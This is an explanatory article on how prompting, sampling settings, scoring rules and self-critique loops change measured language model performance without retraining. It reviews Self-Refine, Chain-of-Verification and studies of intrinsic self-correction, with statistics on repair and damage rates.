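# Whether self-critique loops and prompt design raise model performance without retraining

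## What a test of an unchanged model measures

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a large body of writing, which sets the values of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the program responds to any input. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but the same model can still do well or badly at a task depending on how someone words the request, whether it is given a chance to criticise and rewrite its first answer, and what software runs around it.

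These effects matter to users because a better request costs far less than a new training run, and to safety testers because a model that looks harmless under one set of conditions may do more under another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed fourteen techniques applied after initial training and estimated that most improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. They took their figures from other people's experiments on models that are now several generations old, and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. Some of the techniques also alter the weights slightly. Judging the contribution of those that leave the weights unchanged requires knowing what a test of an unchanged model measures.

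### From a prompt to an answer

Language models work on tokens, chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers outside the field, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It stops when it picks a token that marks the end of the answer, or when it reaches a limit that someone has set. If x is the text supplied at the start and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer y is

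P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

with the same weights at work in every factor.

The starting text x is the prompt, which includes everything the model receives before it answers: standing instructions, worked examples, the question and any earlier conversation. The weights do not change in use, as *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) points out, so a model does not keep learning from the people who talk to it. When a user corrects a chatbot, the correction becomes part of the prompt and has an effect only while it stays there.

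Changing the prompt therefore changes the distribution over answers. A prompt that asks for a single letter puts most of the probability on letters, while one that asks for working puts it on sentences of arithmetic, and the final number then depends on the sentences written before it. The formula implies that wording can matter, but it doesn't determine how much or in which direction.

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle in one run. *You don't need long context* (2026) puts it at roughly 256,000 or more for many leading models. Quality can fall well before that limit. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) distinguishes the hard limit from a smaller effective window, beyond which the model's reasoning gets unacceptably worse.

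Sampling means picking the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Before sampling, the program uses a setting called the temperature, T, to sharpen or flatten the probabilities. It raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales them so that they add up to one. Two candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 keep those values at T = 1 and move to about 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the program always picks the more likely token.

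Lowering the temperature can change a model's expected score as well as make it more consistent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the example of an imaginary true/false test on which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one. The expected score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0, because at temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, which is correct on three quarters of the questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that output can still vary between runs at temperature 0 for other reasons, such as the way a provider groups requests into batches.

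Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering. People usually count it in tokens, since each new token takes another pass through the network. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of working before its answer, so it uses many more tokens on a question. Users can typically adjust the amount of working. The working and the answer count toward the same output limit, so a model with a small limit can run out of tokens before it answers. In one experiment in *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a reasoning model with a limit of 1,536 tokens used them all on its working in 42 of 234 attempts and returned no answer.

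### Where retraining begins

A method leaves a model unchanged if it does not alter the model's weights. Such methods include rewording the prompt, adding worked examples, asking the model to criticise and revise its answer, giving it a calculator or a search engine through instructions in the prompt, drawing fifty answers and keeping the most common, and letting it write for longer.

Two common procedures, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, produce a new model, even when the change is small and the product keeps its old name. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Reinforcement learning has the model produce answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

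The amount of computation a method uses does not show whether it changes the model. In the review by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning a model to use several tools took about 0.1% of the original training computation, but it altered the weights. Prompting a model to work step by step took no training but multiplied the computation for each answer by about ten. An agent that searched over many attempts at a programming problem also took no training, and it used about eighty times as much computation per answer. Methods that avoid retraining can therefore still need much more computation, and they need it for every question instead of once at the start.

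Some methods use a verifier, a program or model that judges candidate answers. If the verifier is a separate model trained to judge, part of any gain comes from training, even though the answering model's weights stay the same. Raising a reasoning model's reasoning effort changes the inference compute. Replacing an ordinary model with a reasoning model changes the weights, even if both have the same family name, so comparing the two doesn't show what prompting can do.

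### A score and its conditions

Most claims about these methods rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and accuracy is the share of tasks that the rule marks as right. It is tempting to read the result as a property of the model. It is better to write it as a function of everything that went into it:

S(model, prompt, harness, budget, scoring rule, tasks)

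The harness is the program around the model that builds the prompts, runs any tools, keeps the history and determines when to stop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms and distinguishes both from the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tests. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* instead uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions, tools and format that the model works from. The budget is the limit on inference compute.

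In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) varied several of these arguments one at a time while keeping the weights fixed. The most extreme result came from changing the budget, the maximum length of an answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.08% on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark with a limit of eight tokens, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The eight-token limit had cut off every answer before the end, so the gain came from fixing a broken test and doesn't show that the model got better at mathematics. Quadrupling the 1,024-token limit left accuracy at about 93% and lengthened the average answer by only three tokens.

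Ordinary tests sometimes cut a model's answers short too, though less severely than an eight-token limit does. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes companies that host open models and cut answers off below the limit the tester requested. One of the models Epoch tested, gpt-oss 120B, needed more than 32,000 tokens to perform at its best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and some hosts did not allow that many.

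The rule used to score finished answers can distort the result just as much. Verma scored one frozen set of answers to the same mathematics problems with three programs for finding the final number. Taking the last number in the text gave 90.37%, and looking for a number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser program, which searched for phrases and equals signs, gave 54.59% because it often picked up a figure from the middle of the working. In another of Verma's runs, on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, a somewhat larger model scored 77.2% when it wrote out its choice. It scored 21.1% when the program instead read the probabilities of the answer letters at a position where the chat format had not put the answer. On a model from another developer, the gap was under two points. These are one author's measurements on small models, and the sizes of the gaps should not be generalized, but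 a setting that is harmless for one model may severely distort another's score.

Even with a sound scoring rule, the same model can fairly be given very different scores, depending on what counts as a pass. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 75% of independent attempts. It passes about 98% of the time if at least one of three attempts must succeed, and about 42% of the time if all three must. Anthropic recommends the stricter measure where users need consistency.

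Test designers do not agree on settings such as the prompt template and temperature. For GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI compared four widely used testing programs and found four different prompt templates, with default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. As late as January 2026, the American standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices in this area were "only beginning to emerge".

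Measured performance, then, is the value of S at one setting of its arguments. Capability is roughly the highest value S could reach for that model and those tasks over all reasonable prompts, harnesses and budgets. "Reasonable" has to rule out a lot, including prompts that contain the answers, which would earn full marks. Nobody can try every setting, so testers measure performance and infer capability from it. NAAIMES points out that a model's score with a prompt that suits it badly is weak evidence of what it could do with a good one. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score obtained and the highest score within reach.

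A low score may mean that the model cannot do the tasks, or that the test setup prevented it from doing them. A high score is stronger evidence that the model can do them, as long as the questions were not in its training data and it did not find a shortcut, such as looking up the answers online.

Writing the score this way also shows why self-critique is hard to assess. A critique-and-revise loop changes the prompt, harness and budget together, because it gives the model new text, needs a program to pass the drafts back and forth, and may use several times as many tokens. If the score goes up, the cause may be the criticism or the extra tokens, and only a comparison with a simpler method on the same budget can separate the two.

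### How much of a difference is chance

Before asking what caused a gain, one should ask whether there was one. Suppose that the questions on a test are independent draws from a larger pool of similar questions. Each scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and if the true accuracy is p, the variance of one such score is p(1 − p). The average of n of them has a variance n times smaller. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

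SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 40% to 60%. Suppose a new prompt raises the score to 53%. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference would be √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so a 3-point gain could easily be due to chance.

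Comparing the two prompts question by question on the same set, as Miller recommends, is better because the luck of drawing hard or easy questions then largely cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of marks, the standard error of the difference falls to 5 points. The gain of 3 points is smaller than that, so it could still easily be due to chance. On the same assumptions, a gain of that size would need nearly 1,100 questions to just reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

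Many published differences are about this size. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one model on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, a score of 77% has a standard error of 3 points, and Epoch found no statistically significant difference between the settings. Repeated runs of a single setting varied about as much as the averages did across settings.

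The formula can also give an error that is too small or too large. The error is too small when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On a reading test called DROP, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. The error is too large when the claim concerns only the questions on the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on those questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider pool they represent. Two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the only remaining noise is variation between answers to the same question, which a tester can reduce by running each question several times. Repeated runs don't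 reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions are on the test.

Choosing the prompt with the highest score biases that score upward, and no error bar on it will show the bias. Suppose twenty equally good prompts, each with a true accuracy of 50%, are tried on the same 100 questions, with the correlation of 0.5 used above. The highest score will on average be 6 or 7 points above the true accuracy, by luck alone. NAAIMES therefore tells testers to choose their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, and calls the failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

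Any method that leaves the weights unchanged raises three questions. First, which changes to the prompt, the harness or the budget raise the score by more than chance, and do they correct errors, use more computation or merely fix a flaw in the test? Second, why would rewording a prompt without changing its meaning affect the score at all? Third, how much can we infer about the most the model can do from the best score anyone has obtained?

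## How a critique-and-revise loop works

In a critique-and-revise loop, a model answers a question, criticises its answer and writes a new one. It may repeat the last two steps several times. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that researchers still cite as the standard example. The paper compares the process to a person drafting a blunt email, noticing the tone and rewriting it.

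### Self-Refine step by step

Self-Refine uses one model and three prompts, each of which starts with a few worked examples of its step. The answer prompt shows questions with answers. The feedback prompt shows questions, answers and criticisms of those answers. The revision prompt adds an improved answer to each example. Madaan and colleagues wrote example criticisms that were specific, pointing to particular words or lines, and actionable, proposing a change, so that the model would write criticisms of the same kind.

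The surrounding program then runs the following procedure:

```
draft = model(answer_prompt + question)
history = [draft]
repeat up to 4 times:
    criticism = model(feedback_prompt + question + draft)
    if the stopping rule is met: stop
    add criticism to history
    draft = model(revision_prompt + question + history)
    add draft to history
return draft
```

The feedback call receives only the question and the latest draft. The revision call also receives every earlier draft and criticism, so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, or when the criticism contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score. With four rounds, the program may call the model nine times for one answer.

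One of the paper's examples starts with a request for a function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to N. The model's first draft loops through the numbers and adds each to a running total. In the feedback step, the model calls this code slow and "brute force" and suggests the formula N(N + 1)/2. In the revision step, it rewrites the function to use the formula. Both versions return the same number, but for N = 1,000,000 the first needs a million additions and the second only a few operations.

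### What Self-Refine gained

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the leading OpenAI models of early 2023. Each cell below gives the score without the loop, then with it.

| Task | How it was scored | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preference of a model acting as judge | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
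| Replying in a dialogue | Preference of a model acting as judge | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Inventing an acronym | Preference of a model acting as judge | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Share of variables that GPT-4 considered well named | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given concepts | Share of concepts covered | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
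| Making code faster | Share of programs improved | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Correct answers | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The average gain over the 21 pairs is 18.7 points, close to the figure of about 20 in Madaan and colleagues' abstract. But that average combines scores that aren't comparable. In the dialogue row, the two scores for each model add up to 100 because they are shares of head-to-head comparisons. GPT-4's 74.6 means the judge preferred the revised reply about three times in four. Two equally good methods would get 50 each, so the 49-point difference shows how much more often the judge preferred the revised reply, not a rise in the share of good replies.

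Human raters also preferred the revised replies to the originals, though they often chose neither. In 100 dialogues with GPT-3.5, they chose the revised reply 36 times, the original 23 times and neither 41 times. With GPT-4, the counts were 54, 16 and 30. The revised replies were generally more elaborate, which may partly explain the preference. Thirteen of the 21 gains were statistically significant by Madaan and colleagues' confidence intervals, including six of GPT-4's seven.

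The mathematics gains were not significant for any model. A gain of 0.2 points on 1,319 problems is about three problems. GPT-4 had few mistakes left to fix, but GPT-3.5 got more than a third of the problems wrong and gained nothing, so lack of room for improvement can't be the main explanation. The problem was in the feedback step, where the researchers told the model that the solution contained an error and asked it to find it. For 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When the researchers used the correct answers to choose which solutions to revise, GPT-3.5's score rose to 68.9%.

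Missing concepts are much easier to find, since the model can compare a sentence with the list in its prompt. This may be why performance improved so much more on that task than in mathematics. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failed revisions in mathematics and code by hand. They attributed 33% to criticism that put the error in the wrong place, 61% to criticism that proposed an unsuitable fix, and only 6% to faulty revisions based on good criticism. A weaker model, Vicuna-13B, couldn't reliably write criticism in the required format and often ignored criticism that the researchers supplied.

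### Free criticism or a checklist

The designer of a loop has to decide how much to tell the critic. To make code more readable, Self-Refine asked the critic for one suggestion. For dialogue, it asked for a score out of three on each of ten qualities, including relevance, specificity and safety. The judge used the same ten qualities to choose between replies, although the prompt for the first draft had listed them too.

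Specific feedback worked better than generic feedback in Madaan and colleagues' tests, but the difference varied by task. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero when it revised without any. On making code run faster, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so ChatGPT kept most of its score without written feedback.

A checklist can also limit false alarms. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model not to assume that the answer is right or wrong. The model must check whether the reasoning supports the conclusion and whether the answer addresses the exact question, including its units. It may report only specific errors, and it may respond "No errors found". The prompt also forbids the model from writing a new answer, which keeps criticism separate from revision.

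Newer models still improve far more when they are told what is wrong than when they have to find it themselves. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields and marked the answers against checklists of about ten items each. Over five turns without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the researchers told the models which items they had failed, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from about 19% to 98.4%. Those items came from the marking scheme, which a user would not normally have. The result is good evidence that the model could revise its answers, but it doesn't show that a checklist written without the marking scheme would help nearly as much.

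### Checking questions and a fresh context

Chain-of-Verification replaces open-ended criticism with factual questions. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) divided it into four steps in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers those questions, and revises the draft using the answers. In their illustration, a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. The model writes a question about where she was born, answers Chicago, and leaves her out of the final list.

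A critique-and-revise loop can work because a model may get a fact wrong in a longer text but answer a narrow question about it correctly. On one set of list questions, only about 17% of the names in drafts by Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, were correct. The model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

If the model answers the questions with its draft still in the prompt, it may copy the draft's errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several arrangements on short biographies, using an automatic fact-checker to measure the share of supported facts. The original drafts scored 55.9%. Writing the questions and answers in one prompt, with the draft in view, raised the score to 60.8%. Answering each question in a fresh prompt without the draft raised it to 63.7%, and adding a separate step to compare each answer with the draft raised it to 71.4%.

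Open questions also did better than yes/no questions. On a harder list task, with each question in a fresh prompt, 22% of the final names were correct when the model asked open questions and 19% when it asked yes/no questions. In the researchers' examples with ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with a claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true.

Much of the improvement came from deletion. On the first list task, the best version cut the average number of wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. In the biographies, multiplying the scores by the average number of facts suggests that unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 and supported ones from about 9.3 to 8.8. This may suit a user who wants a short, reliable text better than one who wants a complete list. Deletion does not explain all of the improvement, because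 the method also found more of the correct answers on a test of short factual questions.

All these checks use the same weights that produced the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the method may therefore confirm a wrong answer, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. A fresh prompt keeps the model from copying a false claim from the draft, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

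### How many rounds, and which version to keep

In Self-Refine, the first round usually helped most. Averaged over the three models, the score for faster code went from 22.0 to 27.0 after one round, then to 27.9 and 28.8. Later rounds added more to concept coverage, which went from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, then to 46.7 and 49.7. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on questions with definite answers rarely kept rising after the first one or two rounds and often fluctuated.

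The simplest policy is to keep the last version, as the pseudocode above does. It works badly when a revision improves one quality at the expense of another. In one acronym run, the model's own marks out of 25 for four successive versions were 11, 17, 12 and 17. A loop that stopped after the third version would have discarded the second, which had a higher mark. For acronyms and dialogue, Madaan and colleagues instead kept the version with the highest mark. This depends on the model marking its own work sensibly, which it sometimes failed to do. In the dialogue task they also left the first draft out of the choice, so the loop could not return to a good first answer.

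### When a round helps

Where answers are simply right or wrong, the effect of a round depends on three numbers. Let a be the accuracy before the round, r the chance that the round repairs a wrong answer, and d the chance that it damages a right one. The accuracy afterwards is the share of answers that were right and stayed right, plus the share that were wrong and became right:

a′ = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

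Subtracting a from both sides gives the change:

a′ − a = (1 − a)r − ad

A round of critique and revision raises accuracy only if (1 − a)r is greater than ad, where a is the accuracy before the round, r is the share of wrong answers it repairs, and d is the share of right answers it damages. As accuracy rises, there are fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to damage. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that r must be more than three times d at 75% accuracy and more than nineteen times d at 95%.

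Assume that one round of critique and revision corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers (r = 0.30) and spoils 5% of its right ones (d = 0.05). A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right gains 6 correct answers and loses 4, so its accuracy rises to 82%. At the same rates, a model that starts at 90% gains 3 and loses 4.5 on average, so its accuracy falls to 88.5%.

If r and d stay constant, repeated rounds push accuracy toward a limit. At that limit a round changes nothing, so (1 − a)r = ad, which gives

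a* = r/(r + d)

In the example, this is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − r − d, here 0.65, so the accuracy after t rounds from a starting point a₀ is

aₜ = a* + (1 − r − d)ᵗ(a₀ − a*)

Starting from 80% accuracy, three rounds raise it to 82.0%, 83.3% and then 84.1%. Starting from 90%, they lower it to 88.5%, 87.5% and then 86.9%. The limit is also the break-even point, so a model that starts below it improves and one that starts above it gets worse. At the limit, each round still repairs about 4 answers in 100 and damages about 4 others.

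*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same decomposition, but calls 1 − d the "confidence level" and r the "critique score". It also found that a prompt that raises one tends to lower the other. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1% when the model was asked each question again with its first answer in view. A prompt that pressed the model to find errors raised its repair rate from 44.9% to 47.9%, but also raised its damage rate from 8.3% to 22.3%. With those rates, the formula gives an accuracy of about 69%, which is below the starting point.

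Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this analysis to many rounds in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated both rates from a single round and predicted accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the measured results. When they varied Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy from 0% to 100%, accuracy always moved toward the same final value. With the prompt "Are you sure?", the final value was below the model's initial accuracy on GSM8K, so accuracy fell.

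These experiments support the formula, but under rather favourable conditions. The program showed the model only its latest answer, so no growing history could change its behaviour from one round to the next. The main tests also used a simpler procedure than Self-Refine, repeating the question without asking for written criticism.

### Why the rates do not stay constant

The calculation for a single round is exact because r and d are the proportions of answers that changed. The limit is correct only if those proportions stay the same in later rounds, and the repair rate will probably fall. Suppose that 10 of a model's 20 wrong answers are slips, each with a 60% chance of repair, and the other 10 are misunderstandings that the model never repairs. The first round fixes 6 of the 20, a rate of 30%. Only 4 of the 14 remaining original errors are slips, so the next round repairs about 17% of them,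 and a limit calculated from the first round would be too high.

Models also differ in the kinds of error they make. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. DeepSeek's correction rate levelled off after one round, while GPT-3.5's was still rising in the third. The paper proposes that stronger models leave deeper errors, in how they set up the problem, which reviewing the answer is less likely to fix. Three models are too few to establish this as a rule, but the finding is evidence against assuming that a new model will have the same correction rate as an old one.

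The rates also depend on what else is in the prompt. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and the revision broke 28 of them. When he added material from another model to the same prompt, the revision broke 100. In a separate experiment on arithmetic problems, predictions based on rates averaged over easy and hard problems could be poor when the mix of easy and hard problems changed. Measuring the rates separately for each difficulty level reduced the error.

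Many published results give only the accuracy before and after a round, which is not enough to calculate r and d. On 100 questions, a rise from 80% to 82% could mean 2 answers repaired and none damaged, or 6 repaired and 4 damaged. If the rates stayed constant over further rounds, accuracy would approach 100% in the first case and level off at about 86% in the second. To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to record whether each answer was correct before and after the round.

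## Whether a model can correct itself without outside help

Intrinsic self-correction is a loop in which a model criticizes and revises its own answer without outside information about whether that answer is right. Within months of Self-Refine's publication, other researchers disputed that such loops correct reasoning errors at all. They objected mainly to how earlier teams had set up their experiments.

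### Gains that came from the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct one in the first place. They re-ran two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). Both methods' inventors had reported large gains, but their programs had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

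Oracle feedback is feedback taken from the correct answer, which a user would not normally have. A loop that uses it revises only wrong answers, so accuracy cannot fall, however poor the criticism is.

Random guessing would produce most of the gain that GPT-3.5 gets from oracle feedback, which tells the model when an answer is wrong. On CommonSenseQA, which gives five options per question, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% after up to two rounds of this feedback. A program that started from the same first answers and replaced each rejected option with a random untried one would correct half of the wrong answers within two rounds, reaching 87.9%.

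Huang and colleagues then removed the answer key, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | First answer | With oracle feedback | One round unaided | Two rounds unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
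| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain disappeared, though some of the losses are too small to mean much. GPT-4 answered 200 questions on each of the first two tests, so its 2-point fall on CommonSenseQA amounts to four questions. Chance is a less likely explanation for its thirteen-question fall on GSM8K, or for GPT-3.5's sharp fall on CommonSenseQA, which was measured on 1,221 questions. Huang and colleagues attribute that sharp fall to the test's wrong options, which often look relevant. Asking the model to find problems with its answer can push it toward one of them.

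Rewording the feedback prompt changed how much accuracy fell but never raised it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 91.5% on GSM8K before self-correction and between 88.0% and 91.0% after one round, depending on which of three wordings was used. Llama 2 70B, an open model, fell from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%.

The loop did correct some answers. In one GSM8K problem, a host invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. Bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75, so it counted the absences twice and got $18. After reviewing its answer, it multiplied 16 by 0.75 and got the correct total of $24. But the model could not reliably tell which answers were wrong, and on GSM8K it spoiled more right answers than it fixed wrong ones.

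Huang and colleagues also tested multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and then answer again. One round of debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 83.2% and used six answers in all. A majority vote over six independent answers scored 85.3%. A second round brought the total to nine answers, and debate scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine answers scored 88.2%. Debate therefore gave no benefit beyond what voting achieved with the same number of answers.

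### First prompts that left out part of the task

One of Self-Refine's larger gains was in writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given concepts, where ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts rose from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues found that the first prompt did not clearly tell the model to use every concept, and that only the feedback step did. When they repeated the experiment with the original prompts, coverage rose from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added an instruction to the first prompt to include all the concepts, the first answers covered 81.8%, and running the loop on them lowered coverage to 75.1%.

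*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed work up to May 2024 and found similar flaws across the field. It proposed that a fair test should begin with the best answer the model can give with the same resources the critic will have. Many experiments began with a weaker answer. Some of Self-Refine's prompts for the initial answer contained examples with the wrong target labels. In several experiments on removing harmful language, the initial prompt didn't include an instruction to avoid it.

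In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown successful self-correction in general tasks under fair conditions when the only feedback came from a prompted model. The exceptions were tasks with answers unusually easy to check, such as the lists of names in Chain-of-Verification. They attributed the difficulty to producing the criticism, since models revised well when they had reliable feedback.

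By 2024, researchers had good reason to distrust the published gains from self-correction, but they had not ruled out that a better critic would produce real ones. Kamoi and colleagues point out that negative results also require fair test conditions, including a strong prompt for the critic, and that most studies had used simple prompts. Huang and colleagues, for example, by default told the model to review its answer and report any serious problems.

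A model can often recognise an offensive sentence when it reads one, so self-correction might suit moral judgement better than mathematics. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly instructed a 7-billion-parameter model to make its text less toxic. Toxicity fell over several rounds and then levelled off. But on multiple-choice questions about social bias, the model reached its best score in the first round, and later rounds didn't change it. The first-round instruction came with the original question, so it took effect before the model had an answer to correct.

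### What newer models repair and damage

Newer models have done better on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tested five models on six benchmarks at temperature 0. Each model revised its own answers once, without tools or access to the correct answers. The researchers chose tasks where they expected revision to help, so the results do not show how it would affect performance on a typical task.

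The satisfiability benchmark is a logic puzzle in which the model must find true or false values that make a whole formula true. BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) contains 23 kinds of difficult reasoning task. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) tests expert knowledge, and the researchers used its text-only multiple-choice questions. The remaining three benchmarks are word games. Each cell in the table below gives the percent accuracy before and after the round. The brackets give the share of all questions whose answers changed from wrong to right, then the share whose answers changed from right to wrong.

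| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 34.6 → 65.0 (+32.5, −2.1) | 75.6 → 93.6 (+17.9, −0.0) | 78.6 → 92.7 (+14.5, −0.4) | 60.7 → 82.9 (+22.6, −0.4) | 97.0 → 100 (+3.0, −0.0) |
| BBEH, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 (+12.7, −4.1) | 28.8 → 31.9 (+9.9, −6.8) | 35.3 → 47.0 (+14.1, −2.4) | 38.2 → 43.4 (+14.8, −9.6) | 80.9 → 82.3 (+1.8, −0.4) |
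| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 (+8.5, −9.8) | 35.0 → 34.5 (+12.8, −13.3) | 39.0 → 42.8 (+7.0, −3.3) | 42.0 → 47.8 (+15.5, −9.8) | 84.0 → 85.1 (+4.0, −2.9) |
| HLE, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 (+9.0, −6.0) | 11.0 → 13.5 (+11.0, −8.5) | 13.5 → 20.0 (+15.0, −8.5) | 16.5 → 23.5 (+15.5, −8.5) | 34.2 → 35.4 (+10.6, −9.3) |

With the five models pooled, the gain was statistically significant on every benchmark. Individually, every model improved significantly on satisfiability and the open BBEH questions, but only DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so on the two multiple-choice tests.

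The damage is easier to judge as a share of the answers that were initially right. On satisfiability problems, Mistral Large corrected half of its wrong answers and changed about 6% of its right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected a fifth of its wrong answers and changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score barely changed because so few of its initial answers were right.

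On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost more than three quarters of its right answers but gained slightly more on other questions, which looks more like guessing again than correcting errors. HLE's multiple-choice questions have at least five options, so random guessing would score up to 20%, and four of the five models started below that. HLE also excludes questions that leading models of the time could answer. A model's first choice may therefore be wrong more often than a random one, in which case almost any change of answer would tend to help.

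Gemini Pro gained between 1.1 and 1.4 points on the BBEH and HLE tests. The Gemini Pro results come from two models, because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the study and the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE, Wordle and Hangman. The BBEH score started above 80%, which left less room to improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro had more room on HLE, where it got about two thirds of the questions wrong, but it changed right answers to wrong ones nearly as often as it corrected wrong ones.

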